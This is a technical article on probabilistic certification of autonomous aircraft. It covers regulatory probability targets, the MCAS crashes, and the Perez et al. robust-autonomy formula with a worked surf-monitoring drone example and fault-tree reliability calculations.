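# Probabilistic certification of autonomous aircraft: estimating the probability of acceptable safety across missions and operating conditions

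## What an aircraft safety approval shows, and what changes without a pilot

Probabilistic certification of autonomous aircraft is a proposed way of deciding whether an aircraft that makes its own flying decisions is safe enough to approve. An applicant would estimate the probability that the aircraft stays within acceptable limits for a whole mission, given how often its parts fail, what weather and traffic it is likely to meet, and how well its software handles each combination. As of 2026, regulators accept parts of this calculation and rely on other evidence for the rest. British authorities were already assigning probabilities to equipment failures on Concorde in the 1960s, but those figures left out the pilot's judgement, which software replaces in an autonomous aircraft.

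### Type certificates and operational approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Their requirements for large aeroplanes are largely the same. The FAA generally requires a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and an operational approval for the airspace, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) into the National Airspace System* (2018). These requirements also apply to aircraft flown from the ground, although small drones can fly without an aircraft certificate if they stay within set limits.

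A type certificate covers a design. To get one, the manufacturer (the "applicant") has to show by analysis, test or both that the design complies with the applicable regulations. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes the first steps. The authority consults the applicant and sets the certification basis, which is the applicable regulations plus any special conditions, and the applicant then proposes how it will satisfy them. The manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts. Authorities certify a flight computer and its software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. This matters for autonomy because a company could not get a general-purpose software pilot approved on its own and then install it in any aircraft.

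An operational approval covers who may fly the aircraft, where and under what conditions. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, distinguish between an aircraft being "safe to fly" and being "flown safely". Design requirements cover the first, and flight procedures and operating rules cover the second. These procedures and rules developed over a century in which aircraft had a pilot on board to follow them.

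Any approval also has boundaries, two of which are the flight envelope and the operating envelope. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, loads and attitudes that the airframe can safely bear. The operating envelope is the set of missions, places, weather, traffic and faults for which the applicant seeks approval (guidance on machine learning calls much the same thing the operational design domain). An aeroplane flying straight and level at a moderate speed may be well inside its flight envelope but outside its operating envelope because it has entered icing that its approval does not cover. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B, uses "operating envelope" more narrowly to mean the normal envelope in the flight manual, together with any changes that emergency procedures make to it. Applicants must also consider outside conditions that the aeroplane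 is reasonably expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. If there is no pilot aboard to notice that the aircraft is approaching the edge of what its approval covers, the software has to do so.

### Worse effects must be rarer

The central safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which the FAA revised in August 2024 through the final rule *System Safety Assessments*. Circular 25.1309-1B explains one acceptable way of complying, and applicants may propose others. The circular's basic unit is the failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or on people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The applicant considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions were lost or went wrong, and grades the severity of the result, which determines how rare the condition must be.

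| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or significantly more work; possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
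| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure for minor conditions is for reference only, and applicants need not calculate it. For the others, applicants usually divide the probability that the condition arises on a flight of average length by that length in hours. A condition with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ on an average four-hour flight therefore has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a failure matters only during landing, the applicant divides its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight. The FAA interprets "about" to allow a result up to twice the figure for major conditions and up to three times the figure for hazardous and catastrophic ones, since data on component failures are rarely precise.

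Meeting the numerical probability target is not enough for approval. No single failure may produce a catastrophic condition, and the applicant must assume that single failures will happen, however reliable the part. There are narrow exceptions, for instance where any experienced engineer would agree that the failure would not occur. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also insufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA describes the figures as aids to engineering judgement and treats meeting them as some, but not necessarily all, of the evidence needed.

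### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic figure has a surprisingly simple origin. When British regulators were certifying Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and estimated that about 10 per cent of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such hazard on an aircraft proved onerous, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

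10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 due to systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

This is the account in the circular's historical appendix, and other accounts reach the same figure from different starting points. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which regulators tightened to 10⁻⁷ because they wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones. Rushby derives the figure without accident data. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic conditions, and none of these conditions is expected to occur in the fleet's lifetime, the limit for each condition is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

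None of the inputs is a measurement of the aircraft under review. The count of 100 conditions is a round number chosen to make the work manageable, and fleets have grown. With 1,000 aircraft, Rushby's assumptions give a total of about 10⁸ hours, and 100 conditions all exactly at the limit would cause about ten catastrophic events. Real aircraft have done much better than that, which suggests that the limit does not determine their safety record. The FAA similarly defends its figures, unchanged since Concorde, on the grounds that the combination of fail-safe design, judgement and numbers has worked acceptably in service. It also states that the figures are not goals for accident rates.

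The inputs also change with the kind of aircraft. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of workshop slides on new forms of air transport, repeats the calculation for small single-engine aeroplanes. The fatal accident rate in cloud and poor visibility was about 10⁻⁴ per hour when the FAA set the rule, systems again caused about a tenth of those accidents, and the assumed number of catastrophic conditions was ten. The result is a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for each condition, a thousand times the limit for an airliner.

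### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

Engineers can measure how often pumps and sensors wear out. Software, however, fails when circumstances trigger a mistake already present in its code or requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the circular in force until 2024, excluded software from its probability methods because nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing. According to the 2024 version, exhaustive testing of complex systems in general may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states a system can be in, or impractical because there are too many tests to run.

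The substitute is development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effect of an error is worse. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which has five levels, from level A for software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition to level E for software whose failure has no safety effect. Each level has a list of objectives, such as being able to trace every requirement through to code and tests. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C.

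Those counts look odd beside the severity scale, because catastrophic conditions must be 10,000 times rarer than major ones, but the software objectives for the two differ by only nine. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the objectives all concern correctness, yet more evidence of correctness is supposed to support a lower rate of failure. One answer, which he takes from earlier work by other researchers, is that the evidence bears on the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Level A work would then make perfection more probable than level B work does. But software can be correct without being perfect, because correctness is judged against the requirements as written rather than as they should have been, and most software errors turn out to be errors in the requirements.

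Even so, the method has a good record. Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He partly credited factors outside the standard, including experienced companies, slow change, and the similarity of passenger aircraft. An autonomous aircraft from a new manufacturer may have none of these advantages.

### The pilot as a safety measure

Many failure conditions are tolerable only because a pilot will deal with them. The FAA lets applicants count on the pilot's response in their safety analysis, provided that the crew can recognise the failure and respond without exceptional skill, exceptional strength or an excessive workload. If specialists find that these conditions are met, sometimes with the help of simulator or flight tests, the analysis treats the corrective action as successful. The calculation includes no probability of crew error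 because quantitative assessments of such errors are "not currently considered feasible", according to the circular.

For example, suppose a failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour and is fatal unless the crew responds correctly. If crews respond incorrectly one time in a hundred, the catastrophic outcome occurs at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, crews could respond incorrectly no more than once in ten thousand failures.

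Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX rested on an assumption of this sort. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. A high reading from just one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

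*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what Boeing assumed about flight crews. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise an unintended movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls. It also assumed they would re-trim immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Based on them, Boeing classed unintended activation within the normal flight envelope as major, which is the table's 10⁻⁵ row rather than its 10⁻⁹ row. Boeing also had pilots try the hazard in a simulator, but its engineers produced the stabilizer movement directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test therefore left out much of what a real crew would face, including the vibrating control column and the warnings of conflicting airspeed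 and altitude that a faulty sensor would also have caused.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered its nose-down inputs for about six minutes but could not keep up with the last few. The Ethiopian crew appears to have switched off the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required, and then switched it back on. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely with the motor off. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

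Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to CBS News' account of the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Three flights and a simulator session are too few to give a failure rate for pilots, but they show that the severity grade and every requirement that followed from it depended on a pilot response that nobody had quantified. MCAS seems to have done what its design called for on the reading it received, which illustrates the difference between correct software and perfect software.

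The NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots. In its 2024 circular, the FAA tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, but it still does not quantify crew error. Vertical notes that there is also no systematic process for checking the assumptions in a safety assessment against the aircraft type's service after approval.

### The design target and the operational target

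The 10⁻⁹ figure is a design target that limits the probability of one failure condition in one type of aircraft. An operational target limits accidents from all causes, including pilot and maintenance errors, weather, terrain and traffic density. NASA distinguishes the two and warns against trying to meet an operational target by setting ever stricter design targets for equipment. Its slides give a rate of 1.54 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, for personal flying in small aeroplanes, and no improvement in the instruments would remove the share caused by poor decisions.

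Without a pilot, it is less clear how to apply this division. In the Concorde calculation, the limit for systems was 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, a tenth of the total, and the remaining 9 × 10⁻⁷ covered everything else, including human error. Once software makes the decisions, some of what used to count as human error becomes a property of the design. A bad decision by the software could be treated as one more catastrophic condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁹, or the software could be given the pilot's share, which could be several hundred times larger. The derivation cannot settle which is right, because the people who made it assumed there would be a pilot.

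In the standard safety analysis, as Patchett and colleagues describe it, engineers check whether a system performs a function when it should not, fails to perform it when it should, or performs it incorrectly. This works for a fire detector, but it does little to show whether an aircraft will make the right decision about turning back in worsening weather when every component is healthy. Nobody certifies that decision in a crewed aircraft because the pilot makes it. Software has the advantage that a tester can put the actual decision-making software through a very large number of simulated situations and count how often it fails, whereas test pilots may not decide as an ordinary airline pilot would on a given day.

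## The basic calculation: averaging performance over weather and faults

The number of failures in simulation depends on which situations the tester chose. The same software will fail more often in a thousand runs in strong wind than in a thousand in calm air. To account for this, Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie proposed in *Evaluation of Robust Autonomy and Implications on UAS Certification and Design* (2012) that a tester measure how often the aircraft performs acceptably in each combination of weather and fault, then average the results, weighting each combination by its probability. They meant the average to help aviation authorities decide whether to certify an unmanned aircraft.

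They wanted to measure "robust autonomy", which they defined as the ability to keep operating when faults occur or else to "safely shut down". An aircraft can therefore score badly because its parts often fail, because its software makes poor decisions when they do, or because of weather that would cause it problems even without faults.

Perez, Alejandro Donaire and Williams published an early version of the idea in the proceedings of a September 2010 symposium in Lecce held by the International Federation of Automatic Control, IFAC (2010), although the 2012 work gives its date as 2009. A second version followed at an American aerospace conference in March 2011, and the 2012 version returned to more standard measures of reliability. In the doctoral thesis *A probabilistic framework for the assessment of robust autonomy*, de Lamberterie (2013) computed the measures for a general reconnaissance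 mission.

The definition also became stricter. Read literally, the 2012 wording would count an aircraft as robust if it kept flying dangerously with a fault. *Risk-management of UAS Robust Autonomy for Integration into Civil Aviation Safety Frameworks* (Perez, Clothier and Williams, 2013) requires the system to maintain a minimum level of acceptable safety whether it continues or aborts. It also adds a loss function, which expresses how undesirable each outcome would be.

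### The comparison with a pilot's licence test

The framework is modeled on pilot licensing. An examiner puts a candidate through a range of scenarios, including simulated emergencies, and watches for sound decisions as conditions get worse. The candidate has to keep the aircraft within its design limits, hold altitude, speed and course to stated tolerances, follow taught procedures and obey the rules. Perez and colleagues want authorities to assess software the same way, by how it performs rather than how it arrives at its decisions.

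The authority could then apply the same test to a neural network, a decision tree and a fuzzy-logic controller. It would only have to check that the software's decisions kept the aircraft within limits set beforehand, not that they were the best possible, and many different designs might meet that requirement. This is close to the opposite of development assurance, where the evidence is about how developers built the software.

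A tester, possibly from an organisation independent of the manufacturer, would connect the manufacturer's flight computer and software to a simulator that supplies the aircraft's motion, the weather, the faults and the other traffic. Perez and colleagues took this arrangement from the offshore industry, where the Norwegian company Marine Cybernetics evaluated ships' positioning and power-management systems. The certificates went to classification societies, whose role in shipping is similar to that of aviation authorities.

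Pilot examiners ask whether a candidate's actions made a good outcome as likely as possible, without requiring a guarantee that every emergency will end well. Perez and colleagues conclude that an assessment of autonomy has to be probabilistic too. The comparison is loose here, because the calculation counts only whether the aircraft stayed within its limits. A hopeless situation therefore lowers the software's score even if the software did everything right, whereas an examiner could pass a pilot who did the same.

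A more serious difference is that a pilot's test can assume extensive prior training and examiners with long experience of how people go wrong. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes the qualification of military pilots as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified trusts that pilot's decisions when something abnormal happens. Software that performs well in a handful of scenarios gives much weaker grounds for such trust. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm and not as a human, partly because its malfunctions are notably different from a person's. It adds that when automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, so there is no licence holder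 to hold to account. These are good reasons to give software a longer test than a pilot's, but they are weaker objections to the 2012 proposal, which calls for many runs in every condition.

Other writers have wanted licences for autonomous systems for different reasons. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for the US Department of Defense, addresses systems that go on learning. Their response to the same input can change over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible. This also affects the 2012 calculation, since results from earlier tests may not describe software that has changed since. In a related brief, IDA proposes that an authority license a system only within operating limits identified during testing, with evidence accumulating through development and use. In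 *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggested that familiar routines such as driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust. Exams may build public trust, but they could do so without giving a good estimate of the risk.

### The formula

The calculation begins with performance indices, quantities that the tester records during a mission. Perez and colleagues list eleven examples, including bank angle, air speed, separation from other aircraft, arrival at a required location and the aircraft's kinetic energy in an emergency landing. Each index has a set of acceptable values. The event Sᵢ occurs if index i stays inside its set for the whole mission. Even a brief excursion makes the index fail and counts the same as a crash.

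The indices follow the pilots' maxim "aviate, navigate, communicate", in order of priority. Staying inside the flight envelope comes first and radio communication last, and an aircraft in difficulty should breach a lower-priority limit before a higher one. The formula does not enforce this order, because it treats each index separately:

P(Sᵢ | D, I) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(Sᵢ | Wⱼ, Fₖ, D) × P(Wⱼ | I) × P(Fₖ | I)

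The vertical bar means "given". D is the test data, and I is background information such as weather records and reliability figures. The left-hand side is the probability that index i stays within its limits on the next mission, given everything the tester knows. Each index has its own probability, which Perez and colleagues call a measure of robust autonomy.

P(Wⱼ | I) is the probability that the aircraft encounters weather condition j, such as a certain wind speed, level of turbulence or visibility, during the mission. It comes from meteorological data for the place and time of year, and it depends on the type of mission. An aircraft that monitors bushfires is likely to encounter strong, turbulent winds, while one used for aerial photography will mostly fly in light winds.

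P(Fₖ | I) is the probability of fault k during the mission, given that the fault was absent at the start. Engineers can compute it for a component from the component's failure rate. F₀ stands for an aircraft with no faults. "Fault" here also covers lost communication links, changes in aerodynamics and even the presence of other aircraft.

The remaining factor, P(Sᵢ | Wⱼ, Fₖ, D), is the coverage probability, the chance that the index stays within limits given that weather and that fault. Software quality affects the calculation only through this factor. Depending on how autonomous the aircraft is, coverage can reflect basic flight control, fault detection, rerouting or avoiding other aircraft.

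The two sums add up the contributions of all the combinations of weather and fault. The formula multiplies the probability of the weather by the probability of the fault, so it assumes that neither affects the other. This would be wrong if rough air or ice made servos fail. The weather probabilities must add up to one, and so must the fault probabilities. If the tester leaves out a condition, the formula in effect gives it a probability of zero.

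### Estimating coverage from test runs

Weather records and component data supply two of the three factors, but the tester has to measure the third, coverage. *Computational Aspects of Probabilistic Assessment of UAS Robust Autonomy*, a companion paper by Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie, also from 2012, describes how to do this.

Suppose that a tester runs one combination of weather and fault N times and the index stays within limits in R of them. Let θ be the unknown true probability of success in that combination. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing that particular sequence of successes and failures is

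θᴿ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

The tester may know little about the system beforehand, so the paper begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the expression above and rescales the result so that its total is one. That gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ is after the tests:

p(θ | data) = [(N + 1)! / (R! (N − R)!)] × θᴿ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

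The probability of success on the next mission is the average value of θ under this distribution. To find it, multiply the posterior by θ and integrate from 0 to 1. The integral of θᴿ⁺¹ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ is (R + 1)! (N − R)! / (N + 2)!, so most of the factorials cancel:

P(success on the next mission) = [(N + 1)! / (R! (N − R)!)] × [(R + 1)! (N − R)! / (N + 2)!] = (R + 1) / (N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones, so the estimate is 1/2 before any tests. After 94 successes in 100 runs it is 95/102, or 0.931, slightly below the observed 0.94. Because of the imaginary failure, the estimate never reaches 1, even if every run succeeds.

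The companion paper also gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for θ, which extends two standard deviations either side of the most plausible value. The standard deviation is √(θ(1 − θ)/N). With 100 runs, the interval is at most about ±0.1, at θ = 0.5. If every run succeeds, the interval has zero width, so it can't be used to estimate how rarely a very good system fails.

### The published example

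The aircraft in the example weighs 28 kg and is meant to monitor surf conditions 1 km off the coast. It has two ailerons, which roll it, and an elevator split into two halves, which pitch it. Each of these four surfaces is moved by its own small motor, called a servo. If one servo fails, the autopilot is supposed to detect the fault and redistribute control among the surfaces that still respond.

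Perez and colleagues simulated the aircraft's approach to its recovery site, but not the landing. They used mean winds of 0, 10 and 20 knots, with turbulence, and five fault states: no fault, or a failure of one of the four servos at a random moment during the mission. They ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

They recorded six indices. The table below gives the coverage probabilities for one of them, horizontal position, which had to stay within 5 m of the planned path. The last column is the average of each row, weighted by the fault probabilities in the second row.

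| Wind (probability) | No fault | Right aileron | Left aileron | Right elevator | Left elevator | Average over faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fault state | 0.7619 | 0.0794 | 0.0794 | 0.0397 | 0.0397 | |
| 0 knots (0.0909) | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 10 knots (0.6364) | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.705 | 0.784 | 0.830 |
| 20 knots (0.2727) | 0.682 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.524 |

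The average for 10 knots, for instance, is

0.845 × 0.7619 + 0.803 × 0.0794 + 0.794 × 0.0794 + 0.705 × 0.0397 + 0.784 × 0.0397 = 0.830.

Weighting the three averages by the probability of each wind gives the measure of robust autonomy:

0.981 × 0.0909 + 0.830 × 0.6364 + 0.524 × 0.2727 = 0.760.

The aircraft would therefore stay within 5 m horizontally of its path on about three approaches in four. The same arithmetic gives the other five results. The last column below gives the results for an aircraft whose servos never fail.

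| Index | Limit | Measure of robust autonomy | With no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | ±60° | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Load factor (lift relative to weight) | ±3.5 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Angle of attack | ±11.5° | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Air speed | Below 30 m/s | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Horizontal position error | ±5 m | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| Vertical position error | ±5 m | 0.821 | 0.840 |

Perez and colleagues judged the autopilot satisfactory on the first four indices and attributed the poor position results to the strict 5 m tolerances. The results match the order of priorities in the pilots' maxim, since the aircraft exceeds its position tolerances much more often than it leaves its flight envelope. They cannot show whether this order held within each run.

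Bank angle and load factor have the same coverage in all 15 combinations. That would happen if every run that broke one limit also broke the other, as in a loss of control, but confirming this would require run-by-run results. A single figure for the whole aircraft, the probability that all six indices stay within limits together, depends on which failures coincide, so multiplying the six measures would not give it.

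None of the six numbers is the probability of a safe flight. An aircraft that strays 6 m from its path over the sea fails the position index without necessarily endangering anyone. One that detected a fault, abandoned the approach and landed safely elsewhere would also fail it, even though it would have met the definition of robust autonomy. The example left out two indices from the longer list, ability to land and the energy of an emergency landing, which would have tested the "safely shut down" half of that definition. It also tested only whether an autopilot could cope with a broken servo, not decisions such as whether to turn back in worsening weather.

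### Where the position errors come from

The averages hide large differences between conditions. In a 20-knot wind with any servo failed, horizontal coverage falls to 0.018, the lowest value in the results, which suggests that the aircraft never held its path. Vertical coverage in the same conditions is between 0.518 and 0.718. In calm air, a failed servo has little effect on either.

The poor results under faults seem to be partly due to delay. Perez and colleagues found that the autopilot took about 12 seconds on average to detect a fault and reconfigure itself. An aircraft flying at just under 30 m/s covers more than 350 m in that time, and the tolerance is 5 m on either side. They suggested shortening this delay first and then considering more reliable servos. A designer could not have learned this from the overall figure of 0.760.

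Yet faults explain only a small part of the shortfall, and wind explains most of it. If the servos never failed, the horizontal figure would still be only 0.813, recovering 0.053 of the 0.240 shortfall from 1. If faults stayed as common but the aircraft flew as well in every wind as it does in calm air, the figure would be 0.981. A 20-knot wind is about 10 m/s, a third of the highest air speed allowed, so a light aircraft can be expected to struggle to hold a line. Perez and colleagues noticed that even the healthy aircraft did poorly in strong wind, and suggested that either the controller needed work or the aircraft was reaching its limits on that path.

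Healthy aircraft in a 10-knot wind account for the most misses. They drift out of limits on only about 15 per cent of their approaches, but nearly half of all approaches take place in those conditions. These approaches contribute 0.075 of the 0.240 total probability of missing the target, more than all the servo faults in 20-knot winds combined (0.064).

An operator could also improve the result without changing the aircraft. Suppose the approval excluded 20-knot winds and the other two wind conditions kept their relative frequency. Calm air would then have a probability of 0.125 and 10-knot wind 0.875, and the horizontal figure would rise from 0.760 to 0.849. A regulator comparing two applicants' figures would therefore need to know the operating envelope used for each.

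### An unexplained ceiling of 0.982

The highest entry in the full coverage table is 0.982, which appears in 47 of the 90 cells. The paper's formula cannot produce this value with 100 runs per cell, because 100 successes give 101/102, or 0.990, and 99 give 100/102, or 0.980. It cannot produce the lowest entry, 0.018, either, since zero successes give 0.010 and one gives 0.020.

About 54 runs would explain both extremes, since 55/56 is 0.982 and 1/56 is 0.018. But other entries, such as 0.941 (96/102) and 0.931 (95/102), fit 100 runs and not 54. In the published plot for one of the 0.982 cells, the vertical axis runs up to 150. That suits 100 successes in 100 runs, where the posterior curve would peak at 101, much better than 99 successes, where it would peak at about 37. Perez and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

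The correction does not change the horizontal result, which is still 0.760 if the two extremes become 0.990 and 0.010. It matters more for the highest-scoring indices. Air speed scores 0.982 in all 15 cells, so the correction would reduce its estimated chance of failure from 1.8 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even the corrected figure would mostly reflect the number of runs, because with 100 runs per cell an aircraft that never exceeded the speed limit could not score above 0.990.

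Small differences between the other entries also deserve little weight. With a failed left aileron, bank-angle coverage is 0.892 in calm air and 0.931 in a 10-knot wind. This is little evidence that wind helps, because the gap corresponds to 90 successes against 94, which chance could easily produce. Both 2012 papers state that coverage for the first four indices is above 0.9, but the 0.892 is an exception.

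### The assumed fault rate

The four fault probabilities add up to 0.238, so a servo would fail on nearly one approach in four. Nobody would operate such an aircraft, and Perez and colleagues give no source for the figures, so they are best read as illustrative. The ailerons are exactly twice as likely to fail as the elevators. The wind probabilities are 1/11, 7/11 and 3/11 to four decimal places, so they look more like round weights than values from weather records.

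The example also allows at most one servo fault per mission. This simplification is reasonable when faults are rare, but if each servo failed independently at the stated rate, two or more would fail on about 2 per cent of approaches. The example has no coverage figures for those cases.

With a 1 per cent chance of a servo fault, split among the four servos in the same proportions, the horizontal figure would be 0.811. The benefit of better fault handling would change much more than the total. An autopilot that flew as well with a failed servo as with a healthy one would add 0.053 to the horizontal figure at the published fault rate, but only about 0.002 at 1 per cent. Whether the 12-second delay is worth fixing to improve this index therefore depends on how often servos actually fail, which cannot be determined by simulating the autopilot.

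## How likely components are to fail during a mission

Engineers work out fault probabilities from failure rates, which give the expected number of failures per hour of use. To turn a rate into a probability for one mission, Perez and colleagues use a standard definition from reliability engineering:

P(Fₖ | I) = P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t).

T is the component's age when it fails, t is its age when the mission starts, and Δt is the length of the mission. Age runs from the day the component entered service, and T > t means the component was still working when the mission started.

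### From a failure rate to a mission probability

Let λ(u) be the failure rate at age u among parts that have lasted that long. The chance of surviving a very short interval du is 1 − λ(u)du. Multiplying these chances together over the whole mission gives

P(failure during the mission) = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(u) du),

where the integral runs from t to t + Δt.

With a constant rate λ, the integral is λΔt, and the probability of failure is 1 − exp(−λΔt), or roughly λΔt when that product is small. A servo with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour has a 0.0002 probability of failing on a two-hour mission. The formula does not depend on age, so a servo with 5,000 hours of use is no more likely to fail than a new one. To match the 0.0794 that the surf-monitoring example assigned to each aileron, a servo on a two-hour mission would have to fail about once every 24 flight hours.

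The failure rate of a part that wears out rises with age. A common model is the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age u is λ(u) = (β/η)(u/η)^(β−1). The parameter η sets the typical lifetime, and β is above 1 for parts that wear out. With β = 3 and η = 10,000 hours, the average life is about 8,900 hours. The probability of failure on a two-hour mission is then about 6 in a million at 1,000 hours of age, 1.5 in 10,000 at 5,000 hours and 6 in 10,000 at 10,000 hours. An engineer who knew only the average life would estimate about 2.2 in 10,000 for every two-hour mission, which is far too high for young parts and too low for old ones.

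Operators manage wear by replacing parts at a set age, but to choose that age they need to know how fast the parts wear. The US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone when its propeller fell off. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that a retaining ring with a history of excessive wear was only about halfway to its 3,000-hour replacement limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that the ring may have worn out early and that investigators found no evidence that it was defective.

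Wear may not be the usual pattern of failure. ElSaid, Adjekum and colleagues (2019), in *A Test-Bed for Measuring UAS Servo Reliability*, cite a breakdown of aviation equipment failures in which 68 per cent follow an "infant mortality" pattern, where the failure rate starts high and then levels off. The three patterns in which failures increase late in life account for only 11 per cent. If a part follows the infant mortality pattern, replacing a proven unit with a new one makes failure on the next mission more likely.

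### Combining parts with a fault tree

An aircraft can lose a function in several ways. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down to the component failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the inputs must fail for the failure to pass upwards, while at an OR gate one is enough. Murtha (2009), in *An Evidence Theoretic Approach to Design of Reliable Low-Cost UAVs*, gives the formulas for two independent parts with failure probabilities a and b:

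AND: a × b

OR: a + b − (a × b)

The OR formula subtracts the probability that both parts fail, because adding the two parts' failure probabilities counts that case twice. Engineers often leave out this subtraction when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a drone loses elevator control if either its servo or its power supply fails, and the power supply fails only if both batteries fail. The probability of failure during a mission is 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the servo and 10⁻³ for each battery. The AND gate gives 10⁻⁶ for the power supply, and the OR gate gives about 2.01 × 10⁻⁴ for loss of elevator control. With a single battery, the result would be about 1.2 × 10⁻³, so the second battery makes the loss about six times less likely. A third battery would reduce the risk very little, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the servo. The AND calculation assumes that the batteries fail independently,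 which they may not do if they share a charger.

AND gates multiply failure probabilities, not hourly failure rates, so the result depends on the length of the mission. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, describe a drone with two navigation channels, each failing at about 10⁻⁴ per hour. They square this to get 10⁻⁸ per hour for losing both, a tenth of their limit for an uncontrolled crash. That is correct for a one-hour flight. Over ten hours, each channel has a failure probability of about 10⁻³, so the probability of losing both is about 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is equal to their limit. Their design reduces this problem by making the drone land after the first channel fails.

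Some trees also use voting gates, which require a minimum number of failures. In Project Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk*, a drone flies away only if at least two of four things go wrong: a compass error, a lost communications link, a lost satellite position, or winds that put the home point out of reach. If each occurred independently on 1 mission in 100, at least two would occur together on about 6 missions in 10,000.

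The top events in Altiscope's trees are crashes, collisions and near-collisions. The first tree therefore includes fixed probabilities that the drone becomes uncontrollable after a failure, which is close to what Perez and colleagues measure as coverage. An analyst supplying fault probabilities for Perez and colleagues' formula should stop the tree at an event such as "elevator control lost", because continuing to the crash would count the autonomy's response twice.

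### The Bayesian-network form

A Bayesian network replaces each gate in a fault tree with a table of conditional probabilities. For an OR gate, the probability of failure is 1 if any input has failed and 0 otherwise. A fault tree is therefore a special case of a Bayesian network, as the Virginia Tech thesis *UAS Risk Analysis using Bayesian Belief Networks* demonstrates.

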